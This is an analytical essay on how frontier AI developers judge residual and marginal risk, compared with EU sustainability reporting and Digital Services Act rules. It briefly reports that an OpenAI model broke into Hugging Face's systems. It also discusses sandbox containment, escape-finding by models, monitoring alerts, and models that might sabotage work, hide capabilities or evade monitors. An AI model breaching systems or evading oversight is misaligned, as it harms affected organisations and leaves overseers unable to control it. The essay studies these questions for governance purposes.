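After its model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI extended these judgments to the period before release. In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards each time.

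During research, OpenAI cannot yet count on a model to behave well, so it relies heavily on containment. The model runs in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, inside a cluster with no live internet access. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. Once employees start using the model for practical work, OpenAI gives it broader access and relies more on the model's good behaviour and on system controls. The same model can therefore have a different residual risk at each stage, even though its capabilities have not changed.

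OpenAI had already delayed training on these grounds in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company put off its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, so that it could first check its safeguards and gather more evidence about the model's behaviour in smaller runs. It also set a target for its monitoring system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

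These procedures leave OpenAI considerable discretion. Its November post says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, but does not require it to. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and is still writing the framework that would codify its practices.

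### How Anthropic changed its commitment

Anthropic once tied its decisions to an absolute standard. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The policy set out AI Safety Levels, packages of safeguards that became stricter as models grew more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

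Anthropic (2026) replaced this approach on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains the current wording of its reasons. Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on what all the leading developers do, and that if a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

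The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, but it makes some commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are following them.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
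|---|---|---|
| **Known weapons:** the model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve existing protections, including filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| **New weapons:** the model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop weapons with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and warn policymakers about the most worrying routes | A similar argument that covers well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
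| **Misalignment in high-stakes settings:** a model that people rely on heavily could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report the model's abilities and tendencies, how Anthropic monitors it, and the overall risk | A strong argument that the model will not do so |
| **Automated research:** models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically because of automation | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test alignment and obtain outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

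Anthropic says it expects to meet the industry recommendation for known weapons and misalignment, but does not say so for new weapons. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi infers from such omissions that the company does not expect to meet the recommendation. thezvi also argues that because Anthropic presents the recommendations as what it would take to keep catastrophic risks low, a company that does less is not doing enough by Anthropic's own account.

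The same critique argues that version 3.0 does not require Anthropic to show that the risk is acceptable before releasing a model. Senior executives and the board can veto some major advances in capability, but the policy leaves them to decide what counts as a good argument for safety. The list of thresholds no longer includes cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Google both treat as a central danger.

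Some of the former requirements have become goals, which Anthropic publishes in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes them as public targets against which it will grade its progress, not as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. A goal like this can improve safeguards without committing Anthropic to a particular response if they remain inadequate.

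Anthropic still holds models back. In November 2026 it delayed pre-training of its next model, the first and largest phase of training, by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety and security and moved more than 100 additional employees to that work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. This is evidence that the company will make a real sacrifice for safety, but the delay was voluntary, and a future management under more commercial pressure could choose differently.

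### How a Risk Report reaches an overall level

Anthropic now explains its view of residual risk in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report is meant to describe what the models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are active, and then assess the overall risk. Anthropic also aims to have credible outside experts review the reports, and its plan for the automated-research threshold includes at least one such review.

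The reports are also to give Anthropic's reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying its models. The policy's introduction describes its aim as making sure that the benefits exceed the costs. Version 2.2 instead required risks to be acceptable regardless of a model's benefits. Under the new wording, a large enough benefit might justify a risk that the old standard would have ruled out. Thezvi concedes that every such decision ultimately depends on weighing risks and benefits, but worries that saying so makes it easier to proceed whatever the risks.

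Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows how the company builds an overall rating for misalignment. It argues for a series of claims:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed.
- The expected harm from the misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that testers have missed, is very unlikely.
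- Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is also a low source of expected harm.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would be likely to prevent it in some cases and only somewhat likely in others.

The report also makes claims about whether Anthropic has considered the right threats and whether someone could deliberately make a model misaligned. It then assesses particular routes to harm and gives an overall assessment. It includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is hardly an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

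This structure is more informative than a single label because a reader who disagrees with one claim can see which conclusions depend on it. The claims about abilities and tendencies describe the danger before safeguards, while those about prevention describe how much safeguards reduce it. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, or might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

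The verbal probabilities are hard to combine, however. Anthropic claims that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from it. One reader might take these to mean 1% and 75%, which would leave a 0.25% chance that the model is misaligned and the safeguards fail. Another might take them to mean 5% and 55%, for a chance of about 2.3%. The second figure is nine times as high, although both readers accept both of Anthropic's claims.

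The same problem affects comparisons over time. In its 2026 system cards, the documents that accompany new models, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Readers can tell that the risk has gone up, but not whether it doubled or rose tenfold. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low. Agreement from an outside organization is somewhat reassuring, though METR and Anthropic could mean different things by "low".

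### The missing limit

None of the four developers sets a numerical limit on residual risk and shows in advance that its safeguards keep a model below it. OpenAI requires that risk be sufficiently minimised, Google requires that residual risk be acceptable, Meta requires a Moderate rating, and Anthropic requires a strong argument. Critics consider this the frameworks' main weakness, because a developer that sets no limit beforehand can always conclude that the risk it has found is acceptable.

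The concern applies even if everyone involved is honest. By the time a company decides whether to accept the remaining risk, it may have spent months and a great deal of money on the model, and a rival may be about to release its own. The people who judge the safeguards often work for the company or were appointed by its leadership. If the standard rests on a word such as "sufficiently", they could relax it without noticing. They would at least have to admit to changing a limit agreed beforehand, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. Thezvi similarly argues of Anthropic's policy that a company that only has to convince itself can always find an argument when the stakes are high enough.

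Developers also assess risks mostly one area at a time, and several acceptable risks may add up to an unacceptable one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) identifies this as a gap. Suppose a company accepts a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe in each of three areas. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3% a year. If five companies each release a model with these risks, it is about 14%, even though no company has exceeded its own limit in any area.

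Some risks also make others worse. OpenAI's 2025 framework warns that a model that had advanced hacking skills and could act alone for long periods might get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI might then be unable to track or reduce any of the model's other risks. A separate rating for biological weapons risk would be too low if OpenAI assumed that the monitoring would keep working.

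### The developers' reply

Developers reply that the science does not yet support numerical limits of this kind. Anthropic says it cannot specify in great detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore asks for strong arguments, but admits that people may disagree widely about what makes an argument strong. OpenAI says it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

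This is a good reason not to demand precise estimates. If a company guessed that the yearly chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, the number could look more reliable than an honest verbal rating. The company could also adjust its assumptions until the estimate fell just below the limit.

Uncertainty in risk estimates is a weaker reason for having no limit at all. A limit reflects how much danger a company thinks other people should have to bear, and the company can decide that without test results. A developer could set its limit at 1 in 10,000 and admit that its estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. It would then have to acknowledge that it could not show it met its own standard. Anthropic already uses numbers for capabilities that are difficult to measure. For instance, it would consider AI research automated if models could replace its research staff at no more than five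 times the cost, or if automation had plausibly doubled the rate of progress.

Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed that developers not be the only judges of this risk. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which companies must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. Amodei wants legislation that would let regulators block training, internal use or commercial release if the risk is unacceptable. Regulators would still have to decide what "unacceptable" means, but they would not be under pressure to recover the cost of the model.

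According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI has suggested a narrower test for the first of a series of shared capability thresholds, which should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Developers can check this, for example, by having a model attempt forbidden actions and counting how many the monitors catch, which is more direct than estimating the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

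## Comparing a model with those already released

A residual rating estimates how much harm people could do with a developer's model, but some of those people might do the same harm with another model if this one did not exist. Some people therefore argue that a developer should be responsible only for the risk its release adds, called the marginal risk.

### The argument for counting only added risk

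Suppose a rival has released the weights of a model as capable as the one in the invented example, and anyone can run it without safeguards. Attackers using the rival's model cause 20 expected deaths a year. That figure stays the same whether the developer withholds its own model or releases it with safeguards that stop 95% of attempts, because every attacker it blocks can use the rival's model instead. The developer's residual rating is 1 expected death a year, yet withholding the model would save nobody. Stronger safeguards wouldn't save anyone either, and they would cost money and might block more harmless requests.

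The argument is weaker if the rival's model has safeguards too. Assume that every attacker tries both models and that the two results are independent. If a share *q* of attackers succeed with the rival's model, and a share *p* would get past the new model's safeguards, the release adds only the attackers who fail with the rival's model and succeed with the new one, a share of (1 − *q*) × *p*. With a gross risk of 20 and *p* at 5%, the results are:

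| Share of attackers who succeed with the rival's model | Expected deaths before the release | Expected deaths after it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival model exists | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 10 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 16 | 16.2 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

If the rival's safeguards are equally good, the release adds almost as much risk as it would with no rival. A developer therefore can't justify a release just by pointing out that similar models exist. It has to show that those models are much easier to misuse, or that the same jailbreaks work on them and on its own model, in which case the release would add less risk than the table suggests.

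The calculation also assumes that the release doesn't create new attackers. A popular chatbot might reach people who couldn't install a downloaded model. Another assumption is that the rival's model will remain available. A company can repair or withdraw a model it hosts, but nobody can recall open weights, so this argument is strongest when the existing model is open. The argument doesn't help a developer whose model is the most capable in the relevant area, because attackers have no equal substitute.

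### When OpenAI may relax its safeguards

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework deals with marginal risk. It applies if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may change how strong its own safeguards in that area have to be, but only on these conditions:

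- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the other company to avoid a race to the bottom. That condition alone would allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot. If 80% of attackers succeed with the other company's model, OpenAI could let 70% past its own safeguards and still be more protective. In the example, expected deaths would then be 18.8 a year, compared with 16.2 if OpenAI had kept safeguards that stop 95% of attackers. OpenAI would have to decide whether 2.6 extra deaths a year was a "meaningful" increase, a word the framework does not define.

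The clause also covers a dangerous model that a rival has developed but not released. Such a model poses some risk, since someone could steal it or the rival could lose control of it, but ordinary attackers can't switch to it. The main argument for relaxing safeguards therefore doesn't apply, and in most such cases the condition on overall risk should prevent OpenAI from relaxing them.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without meeting these conditions. Under section 4.2, its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards. It might approve weaker protection because a rival's was weak, and section 4.2 does not require OpenAI to announce this as an adjustment. OpenAI promises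 to publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise it. Because the group relies on public evidence, a company that publishes little about its safeguards could also look more careless than it is.

### How Google counts other companies' models

Google includes this comparison in its ordinary assessment of residual risk. When a model reaches a capability level for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well their makers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It doesn't list this factor for AI research or loss of control. That makes sense, because a rival's release doesn't make it safer for Google to run a model that might evade Google's staff.

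Google also compares security, and here it includes the AI research levels. It may accept less than its recommended standard of protection for a model's weights if its measures "match or exceed" those that protect comparably capable or risky models. This is reasonable if anyone can download the other model's weights, since a thief would gain little by stealing Google's. But the clause also covers models whose weights are not public. If five developers match each other's security and each faces an independent 2% yearly chance of theft, the chance that at least one of the five models is stolen in a given year is almost 10%.

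Google thinks its security recommendations will be effective only if the whole field adopts them. This is a good argument for an industry-wide standard, but a weaker one for letting one company have less security, especially if that company's model is more dangerous than any other model a thief could steal.

Google's conditions are looser than those in OpenAI's section 4.3. Google doesn't have to tell the public when a comparison has influenced its decision, and its security only has to match a rival's, not exceed it. At the Critical levels Google must still make a safety case, but that case may rely on the comparison with other models.

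### What Meta means by "net new"

Meta's framework covers only catastrophic outcomes that are "net new", meaning that people cannot currently bring them about in the way described with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". The description can specify the scale, the type of attacker or the cost. For example, if people with little training could already make a particular weapon with ordinary laboratory tools, the framework would not cover that outcome. A rival's AI model that made this possible would not exclude the outcome, because Meta leaves general-purpose AI out of the comparison.

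Meta's earlier framework, by contrast, counted other frontier models among the existing tools, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, objected that the framework's "uniquely enable" test did not make clear what "uniquely" meant when another model could do the same. Read literally, the word might have exempted two equally dangerous models from the threshold because neither was unique.

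The current version still uses the phrase in part of its definition of Critical. Even if Meta decided that its model was not Critical on that ground because of a rival's model, its model could still be High for contributing substantially to a threat scenario, in which case it would still need safeguards before deployment.

Meta also compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, including other companies' models. It uses them to anticipate risks and judge which safeguards might work, and it promises to publish their test results alongside its own. Its residual risk analysis also draws on incidents involving other relevant models. None of these comparisons requires Meta to lower its standard when a competitor is careless.

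### Fixed and moving baselines

The Frontier Model Forum describes two possible baselines. A developer can set its risk thresholds at a particular time, such as 2023, and never adjust them. Or it can compare each new model with what is available at the time of the assessment, so that the baseline moves whenever someone releases a more dangerous model.

A fixed baseline gives developers a clear and consistent benchmark. The Forum is concerned that careful developers could be at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and may be unable to keep to the baseline without industry-wide or international standards. A fixed baseline also doesn't account for changes unrelated to AI. If cheaper laboratory equipment made an attack easier after 2023, a developer using the 2023 baseline might attribute the added risk to its model, even though anyone could now get the same help elsewhere.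 Over time, even a modest model might look dangerous compared with the old tools, although people could already download stronger models.

A moving baseline avoids these problems, but it can allow what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one. An irresponsible company can also shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. In 2025, the Forum found that Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including open-weights models, and that Amazon looked for a material increase over other public research or existing tools.

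OpenAI and Google use both fixed baselines and baselines that change as other models are released. OpenAI's capability rating for biology and Google's ratings for misuse have fixed baselines, so a rival's release doesn't lower those ratings. But it may lower the standard that each company's safeguards have to meet.

### How small increases add up

A rule might allow any release that adds no more than 10% to the current risk from all available models. If ten developers release a model one after another and each adds exactly 10%, the total risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original, although every developer has followed the rule.

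| Number of releases | Total risk compared with the start | Increase from the latest release, as a share of the original risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 times | 10% |
| 5 | 1.61 times | 15% |
| 10 | 2.59 times | 24% |
| 20 | 6.73 times | 61% |

Each increase is larger than the one before because the developer measures its 10% against a higher total. By the tenth release, a developer may add more than twice as much risk as the first developer did.

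A fixed baseline prevents this only if the limit applies to the total. If the total could never exceed 1.5 times the original risk, the fifth release would break the rule. But if each developer only had to show that its own release added no more than 10% of the original risk, all ten would pass and the total would double.

The example leaves out anything that lowers risk, such as better defences or the withdrawal of old models. It also assumes that each new model gives attackers something they did not already have. A model that is no more capable, no easier to misuse and no more widely available than existing ones might add no risk. But frontier developers are usually trying to build better models than those already released, so they can't assume that a new model will add no risk.

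### Depending on the least careful competitor

Critics object that, with a moving baseline, a developer's limit depends on its least careful competitor. Suppose three companies have safeguards that stop 95% of attempts, and a fourth releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 20%. The other three could each argue that their strong safeguards now prevent little harm. If all three weakened their safeguards to stop just over 20%, attackers could use those models even if the fourth company later repaired its own safeguards. Anthropic's current policy also makes some commitments depend on what competitors do.

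Judging models by marginal risk can also leave nobody responsible for a harm. If two companies release equally capable models without safeguards, each can truthfully say that its model's marginal risk is zero, because attackers would use the other model if it withdrew its own. Yet withdrawing both would prevent 20 expected deaths a year. The companies' residual ratings would show this danger, so a regulator would need them even if it accepted the marginal argument for a particular release.

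Defenders of these clauses can reply that public notice and a fixed baseline year limit their use. If a company has to announce that it is relaxing its safeguards, regulators can question the decision and the rival can dispute the claim that its own safeguards are weak. If the company also keeps rating capability against a fixed year, a High model keeps that rating, and readers can see that the company is applying weaker safeguards to the same level of danger. OpenAI's framework has both restraints for biology, while Google's has a comparable baseline but does not require public notice.

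These restraints make a decline in standards easier to see, but they do not limit how far total risk can rise. OpenAI doesn't name a starting year in its condition on overall risk. If it measured each adjustment against the risk at the time, a series of adjustments could all pass, as in the example of the ten releases. Measuring total risk against a fixed starting year would prevent this. The Forum suggests that developers could instead commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information for others to do the same. That might stop a company's standards from falling below those of its competitors, but its commitment would still weaken if the industry baseline fell.

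### Whether developers have used these clauses

It is unclear whether any developer has used one of these clauses to justify a release. OpenAI had little reason to use section 4.3 when it published the framework in April 2025, because its releases did not yet depend on safeguards. The decisions it announced in late 2026 strengthened its protections. In September, it said that Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity required stronger safeguards, and in November it said it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

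If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards under section 4.3, it would have to say so publicly. But under Google's clause, the comparison is one of several factors in an internal assessment, so it could decide the result without anyone outside the company knowing.

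## Why corporate reporting assesses harms before mitigation

In corporate sustainability reporting, too, a company could leave out a harm because it believes the harm is under control, and readers would have no way to check. Partly for this reason, many people took the European Union's original reporting rules to mean that a company should judge how serious a potential harm would be without safeguards, then describe what it was doing about the harm. The EU relaxed this approach in 2026, but companies still can't count safeguards they haven't implemented.

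### What companies have to report

The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) set out what large companies must publish each year about their effects on people and the environment. EFRAG, a Belgian non-profit association, drafts the standards, and the European Commission turns them into law. A directive published in February 2026 limits the rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, according to INC's *EU* (2026), a notice from a nut and dried fruit trade association.

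A company reports on a topic if it is "material", meaning important enough to include. A topic can be material because the company seriously affects people or the environment, or because the topic could affect the company's finances. In the standards, effects on others are "impacts", and "risk" refers only to threats to the company's finances. If a chemical leak kills fish, the dead fish are an impact and the possible fine is a risk. AI developers use "risk" for the harm a model might do to other people, which would be a potential negative impact under the standards.

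EFRAG's *2026 Revised ESRS ESRS 1* (2026), the general standard, has companies judge the severity of a harm by three factors:

- **Scale:** how serious the harm is for the people or the environment affected.
- **Scope:** how widespread it is, such as the number of people harmed or the area damaged.
- **Irremediable character:** how far anyone could restore the people or the environment to their earlier state.

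Any one of these can make a harm severe. If the harm hasn't happened yet, the company also considers how likely it is. For potential harms to human rights, severity takes precedence over likelihood, so a company can't easily dismiss a severe harm because it is unlikely. The assessment covers harms connected with the company's products and suppliers as well as its own sites. For example, a manufacturer whose cobalt comes from mines that use child labour is connected with that harm through its supply chain.

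The standards do not specify when a harm becomes material. Companies set their own thresholds, using numbers or qualitative judgment. This gives them about as much latitude as AI developers have in defining capability thresholds, although EU law requires an outside check, called assurance, of the finished sustainability statement.

### How the rule on safeguards changed

The Commission adopted the first ESRS in July 2023. ESRS 1 already included the severity factors, but did not make clear whether a company should judge a potential harm before or after its safeguards. EFRAG addressed the question in *IG1*, its non-binding guidance on materiality, finalised in May 2024. EFRAG dropped the words "gross" and "net" from the guidance, but told companies to include material harms "irrespective of whether actions have been taken" to address them.

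That instruction favours rating harms before safeguards, but a company could argue that it does not apply because safeguards had already made a harm too unlikely to be material. *Draft Simplified ESRS* (2025), an article by the auditing and consulting firm Rödl, reports that companies took very different approaches in practice.

The EU then decided to simplify the system, mainly to reduce the burden on companies. EFRAG called for suggestions in April 2025, published an exposure draft on 29 July and took comments until 29 September. On 2 December it submitted simplified standards to the European Commission, with 61% fewer mandatory items of data. EFRAG estimated that companies would save €3.7 billion in reporting costs between 2027 and 2031, or about €4.7 billion including effects on their suppliers and customers. The Commission adopted the revised standards on 3 July 2026 in *Commission Delegated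 Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), and these figures come from its explanatory memorandum.

The Commission made further changes to the revised ESRS before adopting them, but it does not seem to have changed the rule on safeguards. *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS (3 July 2026) vs EFRAG Technical* (2026), by Belgium's institute of company auditors (IBR-IRE), lists thirteen important points, and none concerns how companies should count safeguards.

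The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 21 September, according to Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS* (2026). XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law* gives 10 November 2026 as the date it enters into force. It applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027. For 2026, companies may use the old standards, the new ones, or the old ones with some of the new exemptions, and they must state which version they applied.

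A company now has to judge the severity of a harm that has already happened by what occurred during the year. If a factory contaminated land in 2025 and removed half of the contamination in 2026, its 2027 report would assess what was left. But the company can't lower the rating by counting repairs it made during the reporting year. In EFRAG's example of an oil spill, containing the spill is mitigation because it limits the damage, while repairing the damage afterwards is remediation. Rödl summarised the December draft as excluding all measures taken in the same year, but the adopted text excludes only remediation.

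The change matters more for potential harms. A company now counts a safeguard if the safeguard is already in place and the company can reasonably assume that it reduces the severity or likelihood of the harm. The company does not count measures it has only planned, or written policies whose effect depends on future action, such as a promise to inspect equipment.

This more lenient rule also has an exception. When a company decides what is material, it must consider that readers may need to know about a harm and how the company manages it, however well the safeguards work. The exception preserves part of the older approach, but companies judge for themselves when readers need the information. A company that wanted to leave a topic out could probably find a reason, although its auditor might object.

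### One factory under both approaches

Suppose a factory stores solvent in a tank beside a river. Without safeguards, there is a 1 in 20 chance each year of a leak that would kill the fish along 40 kilometres of river, so the expected damage is 2 kilometres a year. The company treats expected damage above half a kilometre a year as material. It then builds a basin around the tank that should catch 98% of leaks, which reduces the expected damage to 0.04 kilometres a year.

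| Situation | If the company rates harm before safeguards | Under the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| The company has built the basin and has good reason to think it works | 2 km a year, so it reports the hazard | 0.04 km a year, so it can leave the hazard out unless readers need to know about it |
| The company plans to build the basin next year | 2 km a year, so it reports the hazard | The same |
| The company has a policy of inspecting the tank but has not begun inspections | 2 km a year, so it reports the hazard | The same |
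| The tank leaks, the basin catches most of the solvent, and fish die along 5 km of river | It reports damage to 5 km | The same, even if it restocks the river before the end of the year |

The two approaches differ only when a safeguard brings a potential harm below the threshold. The potential harm from a more dangerous tank might stay above the threshold even with the basin, in which case the company would report the hazard under either approach.

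Whether the report covers the risk therefore depends on how effective the company thinks the basin is. The basin has to stop at least 75% of leaks to bring the expected damage down to half a kilometre. If the company assumes 98% and the true figure is 60%, the expected damage is 0.8 kilometres a year and the report should have covered it. A reader might miss this error, because the report might not mention the tank, the basin or the 98%.

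The result could be different if the same river supplied a town with drinking water. A leak might then harm people's health, and the company would have to give severity precedence over likelihood. A basin that made a leak less likely but no less serious would be a weaker reason to leave the topic out of the report. The same reasoning would apply to an AI model that could help someone kill thousands of people. Safeguards might make such an attack much less likely, but if one succeeded, the deaths would be just as numerous and irreversible.

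### Why rate the harm before safeguards

The main reason to assess harms before mitigation is that a company should not be able to leave a hazard out of its report just by asserting that its controls work, because readers would then not know there was a claim to check. If the company reports both the hazard and the control, readers can compare the control with those at similar factories, ask whether anyone has tested it, and notice if the company later stops maintaining it.

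Omissions are also hard to interpret. Under the 2023 standards, a company that left out climate change had to explain why, but explanations were optional for other topics, according to EFRAG's guidance. A report that doesn't mention chemical leaks might come from a factory with no chemicals or from one that relies entirely on a single basin to contain leaks. The second factory would be much more dangerous if the basin failed.

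The revised standards make this problem worse. The December 2025 draft let companies omit prescribed information that was not material. According to IBR-IRE, the Commission went further and prohibited companies from including it, except as clearly labelled supplementary information. If the company with the basin decides that the leak is not material, it generally has to leave out the prescribed details. The ban is meant to shorten reports, but the decision about how well a safeguard works now has a larger effect on what the public can see.

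Omitting well-controlled hazards could also misrepresent how a company manages its business. Much of a sustainability report describes policies, actions and targets. If every harm with effective safeguards were left out, the report would mostly cover the harms that the company managed badly. Investors would learn little about which safeguards the company most needed to keep funding, and careful companies would get less credit for their work. The exception for information that readers need should prevent the most serious omissions, if companies use it.

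An overly cautious rating before safeguards also does relatively little harm. The factory would have to report a hazard that was under control, but it could keep storing solvent and explain in the same report why it considered a leak unlikely.

### Industry's objection

On 6 May 2025, the European Round Table for Industry (ERT), which represents large European companies, told EFRAG that companies should instead report only the harms that remained material after mitigation (ERT, 2025). ERT said that "gross" was an abstract term that led to highly unrealistic scenarios, and it saw no value in raising a problem just to tell readers that the company had already dealt with it. It added that many companies already used net ratings to manage their other risks, so a separate gross rating did not fit their normal practice.

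The ERT also complained that there was no guidance on whether to use gross or net ratings, yet in the same answer it cited a published EFRAG FAQ to explain what "gross" should mean. Companies evidently found the existing guidance hard to apply, which was a good reason to rewrite the rule whichever side was right.

The objection is fairly strong for factories. It is hard to define a chemical plant without safeguards. Removing the basin is easy to imagine, but the plant also has valves, alarms, trained operators and a tank thick enough to hold the solvent. If the company imagined the plant without any of these, almost any plant would look catastrophic, and the rating would not distinguish dangerous plants from safe ones. Long descriptions of such imaginary disasters could also distract readers from harm that was already happening.

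The objection that assessors must imagine a scenario without safeguards is weaker for AI models, because developers can run and test a version without refusal training or filters, as Meta and Google do. Developers still face some difficult questions, such as whether to assume that the attacker has expert help, but they do not have to imagine the whole scenario.

EFRAG and the Commission accepted only part of the ERT's proposal:

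| What the ERT wanted | What the revised standard allows |
|---|---|
| Companies count safeguards already in place | Yes, if they can reasonably assume that the safeguards work |
| Companies count safeguards they expect to have in place before the harm could occur | No |
| Companies give likelihood more weight for human rights harms | No, severity still takes precedence |
| Companies may not present their own mitigation as a positive impact | Yes |

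The rule is much harder to abuse because it doesn't count expected safeguards. If it did, a company could promise to build a basin before the tank became dangerous, and would not have to admit until later that the promise had failed. But the standard for existing safeguards is not especially strict. A company must be able to "reasonably" assume that they work, which would not necessarily require outside testing or an estimate of how often they fail.

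Rödl points out that EFRAG deliberately left open whether companies should assess financial risks before or after mitigation, and expected them to follow established practice in financial reporting. A factory could therefore rate possible damage to a river before mitigation and the possible cost of a lawsuit after mitigation in the same report.

### Keeping benefits and harms apart

The revised ESRS lets a company give some credit to its safeguards when it assesses harms, but not to its benefits. The company must assess positive impacts "on their own, without netting against negative impacts", so it can't use the jobs it creates to offset the fish it kills. It can report both, and readers can decide how much weight to give each.

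The factory can't describe its basin as a positive impact either. EFRAG doesn't count a company's reduction of its own harms, or its compliance with the law, as a positive impact. If the factory made filters that removed pollution from someone else's plant, those could count, as long as the factory had no connection with that pollution. Without this distinction, a company could create a hazard, reduce it and present the reduction as a benefit to society.

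Companies around the world voluntarily use GRI 3, a standard from the Global Reporting Initiative. For each material topic, a company describes its actual and potential impacts, both negative and positive. It then explains what it has done to prevent or mitigate potential harms, address actual ones and manage the positive impacts. Readers can therefore see the harm, the response and the benefit separately. EFRAG considers an assessment under the GRI standards a good basis for one under the ESRS.

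Reporting benefits and harms separately is especially useful when they fall on different people. Suppose a company's medicine helps 10,000 patients, while waste from the factory makes 100 neighbours ill. A net figure of 9,900 people helped would be arithmetically correct but would not show that anyone became ill. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights take a similar view of offsetting. EFRAG's guidance also warns groups of companies against adding up harms from different subsidiaries if the total would hide severe ones, such as human rights violations.

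A company can still weigh benefits against harms when it decides what to do. The directors of the medicine company might reasonably keep the factory open while they fix the waste problem, but they have to report the harm to the 100 neighbours if it is material.

### What large online platforms publish

The EU's Digital Services Act goes beyond reporting. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. Article 34 requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children.

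Article 35 then requires the companies to adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. Independent auditors check their compliance each year, and the companies must publish the risk assessments and audit reports, although they may remove confidential information. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

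The Act requires companies to consider the severity and probability of each risk and how their moderation and recommendation systems affect it, but it does not require separate ratings before and after safeguards. Some companies still publish an inherent rating, describe their controls and then give a residual rating. Readers can see, for example, that a platform considers the danger to children high without its controls and moderate with them, and can ask whether its age checks and content filters are good enough to justify the difference.

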